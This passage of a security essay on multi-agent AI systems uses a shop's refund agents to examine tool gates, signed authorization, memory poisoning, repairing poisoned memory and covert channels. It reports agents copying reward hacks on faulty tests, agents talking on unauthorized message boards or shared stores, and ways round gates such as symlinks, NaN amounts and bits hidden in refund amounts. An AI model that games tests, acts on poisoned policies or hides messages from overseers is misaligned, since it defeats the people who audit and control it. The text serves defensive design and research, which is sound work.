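        return False                                # no rule for this tool
    signers = {s.principal for s in proof.signatures if verify(s, proof)}
    return (
        any(group <= signers for group in rule.groups)   # required signers
        and proof.covers(call)                      # scope: order, amount, account
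        and proof.issued <= now < proof.expires     # freshness
        and used.add_if_new(proof.nonce)            # not a replay
    )
```

For each tool, the policy lists the groups of people or services whose joint approval is enough. Because "signers" is a set, a principal who signs twice counts once. The gate records the one-time number only after the other checks, as B does with message IDs, and does so in a single step so that two simultaneous copies can't both pass. The code that calls this function must treat any error as a refusal.

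The policy has to come from somewhere the model can't influence. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) gives the example of an agent that an attacker tricks into changing a shop's payout account. If the same agent could edit the list of approved accounts, the attacker could have it add the new account first.

Mellafe Zuvic also examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorized. In a test using LangChain, a call changed the payout account to the attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's gate blocked the identical call because the account wasn't on the approved list.

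A gate can have its own bugs. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's gate accepted "not a number" as an amount, because checking whether that value is above the limit returns false. Leong's gate accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future, because it calculated a negative age, which counted as fresh.

Leong found a subtler mistake in how an earlier gate checked file locations. An agent had permission to delete files in one folder, which contained a link to another folder. The earlier check compared only the text of the path, so it would have allowed all 34 attempts to delete files through the link. A stricter check followed the link to its destination and refused all 34. The same mistake could occur in a refund gate if it approved a refund by customer name and the payment service then looked up a different account under that name.

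Leong ran 1,350 trials with the stricter check, using GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before a model could read them, and no deletion went outside a token's scope. These results confirm that the code follows its rules, but they don't measure how well it would resist an attacker who adapted to it. When a properly signed record contained malicious instructions to make a deletion that the agent's token allowed, the deletion went through in 31 of 42 trials.

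### Leaving no other route

A gate protects the shop's money only if B has no other way to pay. Complete mediation means that every protected action passes through the check.

The idea goes back to the reference monitor in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. Whenever a user's program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements: nobody can tamper with the monitor, it always runs, and it is small enough to test completely. A Honeywell operating system of the time failed the second requirement because it suspended its memory checks while doing work on a user's behalf. The whole operating system would also have been too large to test completely as a monitor, since it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

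*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation among its design principles and warns against reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because someone may have revoked the permission since.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) applies Anderson's requirements to agents by putting a separate process between the model and its tools, as the only connection between them. In the shop, this means giving the payment provider's password to the gate and not to B. If B can run arbitrary code on a machine where the password is stored, it can pay without going through the gate. Leong's gate also left a code-execution tool off its list of protected tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro called that tool three times, though the sandbox didn't run the calls.

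The same condition applies to text entering the model. Leong points out that a system that checks signatures only on memory records will still let in the same false claim if it arrives as a tool's output.

Even a gate that checks everything can still be wrong if the information it uses is wrong. In an example from *Agenra* (2026), an attacker has taken over a directory, so the gate gets the wrong address even though it looks it up correctly. The gate also can't enforce a rule that nobody has written, such as Alice's condition about the courier.

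### Who delivers, who authorizes and who executes

A gate that requires several signatures raises the question of how many signers an attacker has to control. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, answer it by describing a group of agents in three separate ways:

- Delivery: which agents can send messages to which others.
- Authorization: which groups of signers can jointly approve each protected action.
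- Execution: which agents can request the action from the tool, and whether the tool checks the proof when they do.

In their example, an agent passes on a signed claim that a manager has approved a $100 expense. That agent may have no authority to approve expenses and no access to the payment tool, but it can still affect the outcome because an agent with access reads its message.

For an action x, let Qₓ be the list of signer groups that can approve it. The authority cut is the size of the smallest group on the list:

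κ(x) = min { |Q| : Q is in Qₓ }

The cut is the number of signers an attacker must control to get a false claim past the gate. It is one if any single signer can approve an expense, and two if any two of three signers must agree. Passing the claim through more agents doesn't change the cut, because delivering a message adds no signature.

Zhu and colleagues assume that each signer controls its own key, that nobody can forge or share keys, and that honest signers don't approve false claims without support. They also assume that the gate has no independent way to check whether a claim is true. If the shop kept two of the three keys in one signing service, an attacker would need to take over only that service. The cut also doesn't account for an attacker who can get around the gate.

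### Requests with invalid proofs

To test how models respond to proofs, Zhu and colleagues wrote pairs of tasks containing the same claim, such as "the expense is approved". The claim was true in one task and false in the other, but the model had no way to tell which was which. In one experiment, the claim was false and its proof was invalid. Each model had 240 trials:

| Model | Requested the action | Gate allowed it |
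| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the gate's design. The middle column shows that a gate failure would hardly matter with GPT-5.4 or Claude in these tasks, but would matter in more than half the trials with the other two models. After each of the 257 refusals, the researchers showed the model the true state of affairs, and it always chose a safe next step.

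The models could react only to defects they could see. Another test covered ten kinds of defect, and only the reuse of an old proof made at least three of the four models much less likely to request the action. The old proof's date was visible in the text, but an invalid signature looks much like a valid one.

### How signs of authority affect a model

An earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues compared unsigned claims with claims from an agent that had both an authenticated identity and delegated authority. Only Claude and Nemotron passed the checks for inclusion. With these credentials, the models made requests based on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and requests based on true claims increased by similar amounts. The models received the same text whether a claim was true or false, so they could not have distinguished between them. The credentials made both models more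 likely to act, but the experiment doesn't show whether the identity or the delegated authority was responsible.

Zhu and colleagues then varied the signs of identity without giving anyone authority to approve the action. These are the shares of false claims on which each model chose to act:

| What accompanied the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
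| Nothing | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Words claiming authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| A verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Old or out-of-scope credentials | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Details unrelated to authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

A verified identity made Nemotron stop acting on false claims, but also on true ones. The unrelated details, which were meant to have no effect, raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%, so its response may have had little to do with identity. Claude never acted and Llama nearly always did, which left little room to detect an effect of identity in either. The experiment covers only three models because the researchers didn't complete the GPT-5.4 trial run.

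The route a message took made little difference when its final wording stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons across the four models showed a large effect. When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, switching from one tested route to another lowered the rate at which GPT-5.4 acted on false claims by 33.3 percentage points and raised Llama's by 6.7. The routes differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

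### Testing the authority cut

Zhu and colleagues tested what happens as an attacker gains control of more signers. In the first version, Claude never requested the action on a false claim while the attacker controlled too few signers to make a valid proof. Once the attacker controlled the only signer needed, Claude requested it in 40.0% of trials. Nemotron requested it in 40–50% of trials even when the attacker controlled no signers. The cut limits which proofs an attacker can make, but it doesn't predict what a model will request.

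The two-of-three rule may also discourage legitimate actions. Under it, Claude requested the action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true.

In a later version with 80 tasks, the gate acted on no false claims when the attacker controlled fewer signers than the cut, and on all of them when the attacker controlled enough. It also acted on every true claim. Only Llama was used in this test. Zhu and colleagues left out Claude and Nemotron because the two models didn't behave as required in trial runs, although their answers were correctly formatted. The researchers acknowledge that this could exclude models for being cautious. The results show that a valid proof of a false claim can pass the gate, but not how often other models would present one.

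They also tried to test delivery, authorization and execution together, but excluded the results because some messages between agents had the wrong format.

### When three signers make the same mistake

The authority cut assumes that honest signers don't approve false claims without support. AI signers can break that assumption by mistake, even when no attacker controls them. A two-of-three rule protects against one signer's mistake, but how much it helps depends on how often signers make the same mistake.

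Suppose, as an illustration, that each signer wrongly approves 5% of bad refunds. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three err together with probability

3(0.05)²(0.95) + (0.05)³ ≈ 0.7%

If they always err together, the probability is 5%, the same as with one signer. For cases in between, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a model in which some errors have a common cause that affects every signer, and the rest are independent. Applied to the invented 5% rate, it gives:

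| Share of each signer's errors with a common cause | Bad refunds approved by at least two of three |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.7% |
| One fifth | 1.5% |
| Half | 2.7% |
| All | 5.0% |

Even if only a fifth of the errors are shared, the risk doubles.

Using three copies of one model is the simplest way to get three signers, but the copies can make the same errors. A different random seed changes only the random part of an answer, although *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a voting design, assumes that it makes the copies' errors independent. When small models estimated quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), repeated answers varied almost independently around the model's average for each question. That average could be wrong, and asking again didn't correct it. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), where models that process images chose points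 to click on, a second call to the same model repeated 64–83% of the first call's errors.

Different models help, though less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements then gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

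A majority vote among models may also do no better than its best member. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read the official hazard codes for chemicals from web pages. On substances with several codes, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 69, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 70. The majority vote was wrong once in 70 runs.

Signers that reason independently can still fail together if they read the same false evidence. Suppose all three signers rely on a false entry in the shop's shared memory that marks the parcel for order 81 as lost. The authority cut is two, but an attacker who plants that one entry may get all three signatures without stealing a key.

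*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes counting the smallest number of faults that could reach enough signers to approve an action. For the shared memory entry, that number is one. Adding a fourth and fifth signer while still requiring only two approvals can't raise it, because any two signers who could approve the entry before still can.

A simulation by He and Yu tested a vote in which two of three reviewers had to approve an action and one source of evidence was false. When all three reviewers used that source, they approved 97.3% of unsafe actions, and giving them different models reduced this only to 96.8%. When each reviewer had a separate source, they approved 6.7%, even with the same model for all three. The simulated reviewers followed probabilities that He and Yu had chosen, so these figures illustrate the argument but don't measure how real models behave.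 The simulation also left out faults in the model, which could still affect all three reviewers if they share one.

The shop could have one signer check the courier's tracking service, another the order database and a third the customer's messages. As with the trusted sources in Louck's design, this helps only if the sources don't copy their data from one another.

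## Harmful influence through authorized messages

Suppose the shop keeps a record of finished refunds that all its support agents can read. One agent skips the courier's confirmation to finish a case faster, and the case system marks the case "resolved". Other agents read the record and start doing the same. There is no attacker and the record contains nothing false. Every message has a valid signature, every agent has permission to write to the record, and every refund is within the limit.

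### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up bad behaviour from one another in this way. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

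Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer the faulty test expected. In teams, agents could also open a file of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted the cheats and rejected the honest solutions.

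When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling team members that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid didn't choose which of these agents saw a cheat, so part of that gap could come from problems that were easy to cheat on. A later experiment removed this doubt by controlling what the file contained:

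| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the file | With one | With three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found that cheating passes between agents. Small open models could lead stronger commercial ones to cheat, and a system could end up sending more of its work to the agents that cheat. Other Claude models may not behave as well as Opus 5.5. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues' tests.

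Most of Vaid's results come from one model, Luna, which accounted for 16,129 of the agents. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

### Rejections and warnings

Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. Even a rejected cheat shows them a method that passes the tests. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

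Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the file had no labels, compared with 82% when the file already showed the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each containing one agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

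None of the 17 experiments used signed or authenticated messages. Names and labels were plain text, and Vaid hashed the chat messages only for the study's own records. Signatures could stop an agent from inventing an acceptance, but they would probably not have stopped the spread, because in the live teams the teammates really had written the code and the check really had accepted it. It's hard to predict whether visible signatures would have made agents copy more or less, because models react so differently to signs of identity.

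Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Similarly, the shop could mark a refund "resolved" only after a program has checked it against the courier's records.

### A false policy that anyone can upload

An outsider can get the same kind of influence with one document. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies a team of three agents that retrieve company policies, summarize them and write a report. The agents share a memory containing 90 genuine documents. The attacker uses the ordinary upload form to add one document written like a company policy, and it leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules forbid.

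The researchers prepared 70 such documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. Two safety classifiers, one of them trained to detect memory poisoning, flagged none of them. With gpt-oss-20b, 65 of the documents raised the share of outputs with a forbidden identifier, by an average of 69 percentage points, or about 64 across all 70. The increase was 51 to 64 points for the other four models. In 59 of the 65 cases, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning cited the document as its authority for including the identifier.

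It is hard to tell how much of this would apply to a real company. All five models were small open ones, and gpt-oss-20b had also generated many of the documents. A large company's memory would contain far more genuine policies for the agents to attend to. The measured harm also depends on the method used. In one comparison, a text search found forbidden identifiers in 19% of outputs, while a model acting as judge found them in 88%.

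Ahad and colleagues then applied three existing diagnostic methods, all of which use language models to read logs, to 64 of the failures. One attributed every failure to the model, one attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and one classified all 64 as ambiguous. The researchers emphasize the first result because a company relying on it would retrain the model and leave the false policy in place.

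They also offer a proof that nobody can distinguish a poisoned memory from a badly trained model by auditing the model and its session logs, if the logs don't show where a document came from. An uploader's signature would have been valid, so it wouldn't have stopped the attack by itself, but it would have given investigators a lead. It would also have let the company enforce a rule that only its compliance staff can publish policies.

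The researchers' defence labels uploaded documents as external and removes instructions about which fields to include. It blocked 107 of 110 attacks. The researchers concede that an attacker could reword the instructions, or that an agent's summary could lose the label, which is another case of the laundering problem.

### How a team's structure affects misuse

Sometimes no single message looks harmful, even though the whole task is. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents harmful user requests to carry out in a web browser, in code or on a desktop computer. In one arrangement, a lead agent split the task among four specialists. In the browser, one opened pages, one filled in forms, one scrolled and one clicked. A specialist told only to fill in a form may not be able to tell that the whole task is harmful.

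These are the shares of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed:

| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Lead agent and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| The same, with shared memory | 33.0% | 23.8% | 9.1% |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists as equals | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |
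| The same, with shared memory | 8.0% | 15.0% | 18.2% |

Most teams were less safe than a single agent, but no arrangement was safest everywhere. The chain did worst on code, perhaps because each agent received the previous one's work as an ordinary specification. Teams of equals did best in the browser, where each agent could see the whole request and refuse it. Shared memory had no consistent effect. It can show agents that a task is harmful, but it can also help them complete it. The desktop figures are uncertain because a difference of 4.5 points is only two tasks.

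Better safety training reduced the problem. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement, and none of the code tasks.

The experiment shows that a team of agents can do something its members would refuse to do alone. It doesn't show how harm spreads from one agent to another, because Hagag and colleagues measured direct misuse by a user and didn't test poisoned memory or hostile agents. If the lead agent signed every instruction, each specialist could confirm that its instructions were genuine, but the signatures wouldn't show what the instructions were for.

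### Recalling a bad entry

Signatures become more useful once somebody has noticed the harm. Suppose a contractor has permission to upload documents to the shop's memory. On Monday, the contractor adds a signed procedure: "Refund lost parcels up to $150 without waiting for the courier." Alice notices on Thursday. By then it has had these effects:

| What happened | What the records show | What Alice can do |
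| --- | --- | --- |
| The contractor uploaded the procedure | The contractor's signature | Withdraw it and revoke the contractor's permission to write |
| A summarized it | A's signature and a link to the procedure | Withdraw the summary |
| C turned the summary into a checklist | C's signature and a link to the summary | Withdraw the checklist |
| D wrote a note after reading the procedure | D's signature, but no link because of a fault | Nothing, until someone finds the note another way |
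| C requested three refunds of $120, and B paid them | Signed requests that cite the checklist | Find all three and try to recover $360 |
| C emailed 40 customers about the new rule | C's signed request to send the email | Send a correction |

Signatures alone would show Alice that C requested a bad refund, but C had only followed the checklist. The links let her trace the refund back through A's summary to the contractor, so she can withdraw the right entries without shutting down A and C.

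Revoking the contractor's permission stops new uploads but leaves the procedure in the memory. The memory also has to stop returning it in searches, as with the outdated policies that Shen and colleagues tested, though Alice can keep a copy for investigators. If she instead withdraws everything the contractor signed, she may lose useful documents. If someone stole the contractor's key and Alice knows roughly when, she can use the order of entries in an append-only log to identify those made before the theft.

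In tests described in *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the poisoned memory entry and searching again restored clean behaviour in more than 90% of the responses the entry had affected. Finding the poisoned entries and removing only those is harder. In *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents given a general request to clean up their own poisoned memories removed or neutralized the malicious content without losing any required genuine memory in only 56.1% of cases. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, found that a record of each entry's source was the most useful information for repairing a poisoned memory.

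### When a link is missing

*MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a system for recalls like Alice's. It withdraws the bad entry and everything derived from it, rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, and tests each item before returning it to use. Six ordinary memory systems left 69.8–94.3% of the affected items available after a source changed. *MemoRepair* left none, which follows from its design as long as every link is present.

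Losing even a few links does a lot of damage:

| Links lost | Affected items still available |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

One missing link can hide every item beyond it. The figures roughly fit a simple model in which the system finds an item only if 19 links in a row all survive:

1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17%  and  1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

In Alice's case, D's note stays in use, and so does anything other agents write from it. She could also search for entries with similar wording or check everything D wrote after the upload.

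Much of the withdrawn material may not be recoverable. After deletions, Zhao and colleagues could rebuild and validate 22.4% of the repairable items on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. The remaining items often could not be restored because they needed the deleted source.

Withdrawing the procedure from memory doesn't remove it from the conversations of sessions that have already read it. Among Vaid's agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. It therefore makes sense for Alice to end the affected sessions and start new ones.

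### What the agents have already done

A complete recall still doesn't bring back the $360. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies agents' actions by how fully they can be reversed. The shop can restore the earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state and the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The shop has no authority to take back the refunds, because the money now belongs to the customers, and it can't fully undo the email, because customers have already seen or acted on it. The shop can ask for the money back and send a correction, but some customers may already have made plans based on the first email.

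Restoring the shop's own records can also cause harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its state before the agent acted, but also erased the other person's row. If Alice restores Monday's case files, she may similarly lose everything staff have added since.

### Working out who was responsible

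The contractor's signature doesn't show that the procedure caused the refunds, since C might have requested them anyway. Ahad and colleagues propose removing memory entries one at a time and rerunning the agents until the harm disappears. Their method identified the planted document in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios and flagged no entries in 14 harmless ones.

The test can fail when there are several causes. If two documents each contain an instruction for C to skip the courier, removing either one changes nothing. *HANSARD* (2026) describes how agents could exploit this by spreading a harmful act among themselves so that no single agent's part is necessary.

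Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, give a partial answer. In their system, every message has a signature, lists the messages it acts on and states its intended effect. After an incident, the system looks for the smallest set of messages X whose removal would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding another set W as it was. Each message in X gets the score

responsibility = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

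so two messages that were each enough to cause the refund score ½, and a single necessary message scores 1.

A dishonest agent can still implicate an honest one. Suppose an attacker controls D and has it request a bad refund only after A posts a routine status update, which D then cites. The refund would not have happened without A's update, so A gets a score of 1, and every signature is valid. Du and Chen therefore call an agent culpable only if its own signed conduct also broke a rule that was already on record. A broke no such rule, so D is found culpable.

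*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) concludes that even a large log isn't enough for investigators unless it links an agent's assigned role to the route a message took, the first agent that acted on it and what happened as a result.

Du and Chen's guarantees also depend on nobody stealing a key and on being able to rerun the agents exactly. Most companies use externally hosted models, whose answers can vary, so they would get only statistical evidence. Finally, the method assumes that agents influence one another only through the recorded messages. If D had learned the contractor's rule from a filename or a shared web page instead, the record wouldn't show it.

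## Communication outside the authorized channels

B refuses an unsigned refund request because software checks every request before B pays. But suppose C saves an unsigned note, "Skip the courier on lost parcels", in a folder that D can also open, and D follows it because no program checks the note for a signature. A signature check works only if the receiver refuses unsigned input, so it doesn't stop two agents from communicating through a place where one can write and the other can read. This can happen even if neither agent intends to cooperate, as long as the reader uses what it finds.

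The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorized message board.

### Agents that read each other's notes

Agents can exchange information through a shared store without knowing that they share it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model short arithmetic tasks and a shared store. Each agent's prompt described the store as its own scratch space and did not mention other agents. Two of the agents each received half of the same problem. In one trial, one agent could add the digits of 861298 to get 34 and another could add the digits of 659838 to get 39, but both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326.

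A second researcher rebuilt the software from a written protocol, and each version ran 50 trials of every arrangement. These are the trials in which both agents gave the right joint answer, with the original version first:

| Store | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | 49 and 47 | 0 and 1 |
| Shared, without a reminder to look again | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Private to each agent | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
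| Both halves already in the store | 50 and 50 | 48 and 50 |

The prompts and tools were identical for the shared and private stores, so GPT-6 Astra's successes depended on the sharing. They also depended on an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. Every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was still empty, and without that instruction GPT-6 Astra almost never looked again.

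Claude Sonnet 5's agents seldom saved their half, so they rarely succeeded, but they nearly always used a value that was already stored. In the main study of nine models, agents saw another agent's entry in a listing in 501 trials and read such an entry in 493 of them. A company therefore can't rely on a model just because its agents didn't exchange information in earlier tests. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating the stores.

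The experiment doesn't show that the agents meant to communicate. With the reminder, at least one of the two GPT-6 Astra agents working on the joint problem wrote to the store in every trial, whether the store was shared or private. Without the reminder, at least one wrote to it in roughly half the trials with either kind of store. Since sharing made little difference to how often they wrote, the agents were probably keeping notes for themselves. The tasks also made sharing easy by naming the missing value, which gave both agents the same label for it.

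Signing the entries would have made little difference, because all four agents were allowed to use the store and would have had valid keys. It would have helped only if the store had also blocked each agent from reading entries signed by the others, which would have given each agent, in effect, a private store.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the data reaching the program's owner. Access rules alone don't solve this, because the program needs the data to do its job. If the program leaks the data, the customer will usually see no sign of it.

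Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds:

| Channel | What it is | In the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage | A place where one program can write and another can read | A folder that C and D both use |
| Legitimate | An output the program is supposed to produce, such as its bill | C's signed refund request |
| Covert | An effect that was never meant to carry information | The load C puts on a shared machine |

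C's note in the folder uses a channel that isn't on the company's list of approved channels. Once the company finds the folder, it can close the folder or start checking what goes into it. If C instead gives its refund request a second meaning that D understands, it is using an approved channel, and closing that channel would stop refunds.

The surest way to prevent unauthorized communication is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, but Lampson considered this impractical. Otherwise, someone has to list and block every channel. Lampson doubted there would ever be a rigorous way to find them all, even in a moderately complex system.

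### Unapproved meaning in an approved message

A valid signature shows that C wrote "$120", but not why C chose that amount. If C can request any whole number of cents up to $200, the amount has 20,000 possible values, so it could carry up to log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3 bits to anyone who can read the request. The request would still pass every check on its signature, limit and freshness.

Lampson's remedy is masking, in which the caller decides what goes into the channel. In the 1973 example, the customer computes the bill from published prices and the owner accepts or rejects it. For refunds, a program outside C could take the amount from the order database. C would then decide little more than whether to make the request. Where masking takes too much work, the company can limit the channel's capacity. For example, replacing a free-text explanation with a choice of eight reasons reduces that field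 to three bits.

A smaller leak may do as much harm as a larger one. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that a capable agent might pick out the most damaging fact it holds, which an ordinary program has no reason to do. Suppose the shop wants to hide from its marketing agent whether a customer is under investigation for fraud. Revealing that takes only one bit, so a three-bit limit on leaks would protect most of the customer's file but not that fact.

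According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage also limits harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak.
- The two agents don't have enough common knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is too small to carry that fact.

This argument is theoretical, and some of the evidence cited that agents can coordinate this way is preliminary. Still, it is a good reason for the shop to limit the harm directly. C doesn't need the fraud file to refund a parcel, so the shop can keep the file from C. A tool gate can also keep payments within Alice's limit whatever C and D tell each other, although it can't make an agent forget what it has learned.

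Schroeder de Witt also warns that authentication can hinder oversight. An investigator may want to pose as one agent to test whether another will collude, but this won't work if the agents can authenticate each other. If the company runs the signer, it can still sign a test message in an agent's name, so the problem is more serious when agents have their own keys.

### Permissions that travel as text

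Any channel that carries text can also carry a signed permission. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes a certificate system, SPKI, in which the holder of a permission can give a copy to anyone. The paper contrasts SPKI with operating systems that keep permissions separate from ordinary data, where one program can pass a permission to another only if it already has access to that program. A company using such a system can prevent the transfer by not connecting the two programs.

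In 1984, Boebert argued that capability systems couldn't stop secrets from moving to less trusted programs, because a program could store a permission where another would find it. Miller and colleagues replied that such a leak is possible only if the system lets programs send permissions wherever they can send data. Agents' tokens are usually data, so Boebert's objection applies to them.

AgentCap and similar designs reduce the problem by naming the agent that can use each token, so a copy is useless to anyone else. But A can still use its own token to do what C asks, so if C can reach A through an unlisted channel, C can benefit from A's permission without holding it.

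### A check that neither agent controls

Complete mediation, applied to communication, means that a program outside both agents controls every path between them. The program can then block unauthorized messages even if both agents try to exchange them. For example, if the operating system denies D access to C's folder, D can't read the note there.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that can divide a computer into partitions and let information pass between them only as its configuration allows. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce this restriction. Even if all the software running on top of the kernel is malicious and working together, two partitions with no permitted path between them can't communicate through any storage the kernel controls.

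The proof assumes that the hardware, compiler, assembly code, startup code and configuration are correct, and it doesn't cover channels that depend on timing. Murray and colleagues also had to forbid some kernel features between partitions, including a few whose risk wasn't obvious, which supports Lampson's doubts about finding every channel by inspection. The kernel doesn't check the meaning of messages sent over paths that the configuration allows. It also can't control a ticket system on another company's servers that both agents can log in to.

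### An inventory for a small team

In 1983, Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* proposed a systematic way to look for unauthorized channels. The analyst lists every resource that more than one process can use, marks which operations can change each resource and which can detect a change, then examines the resources that have both marks. The method also follows indirect paths. For example, if a program copies tickets into a task list, anyone who can write a ticket can influence the agents that read the tasks. Kemmerer says the method increases confidence that the list is complete but doesn't guarantee it.

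Ordinary development tools have several places where agents can communicate outside the authorized channels. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which coding agents share a task list and send messages to one another's mailboxes, all stored as files on the user's computer. Claude Code removes mailbox entries that don't match the message format, but a correct format doesn't show who wrote an entry. Developers can also attach a hook, a program that runs when an agent creates a task and can block the task. A hook could require a signature, though an agent that can edit the task files directly might get around it.

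Suppose three agents maintain the shop's refund software: a planner, a coder and a tester. Before anyone improves the set-up, its inventory might look like this:

| Place | Who writes and who reads | Who signs and who checks | What happens to unsigned content | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repository | The coder writes, all read | The coder's signer signs; the server checks only the main branch | The main branch refuses it; other branches accept it | Check signatures on every branch |
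| Task list | All write and read | Nobody | Agents act on it | Sign tasks and refuse unsigned ones |
| Mailboxes | All write, each reads its own | Nobody signs; software checks the format | Software delivers it | Sign messages and refuse unsigned ones |
| Test results | The tester writes, all read | Nobody | The others rely on it | Have the program that runs the tests sign them |
| Tickets | Customers and all agents write, all agents read | Nobody | Agents read it | Remove agents' write access; treat customers' text as untrusted |
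| Working files | All write and read one folder | Nobody | Agents read it | Give each agent its own folder |
| Package cache | All can change and read it | Nobody | Software reuses it | Give each agent its own cache |

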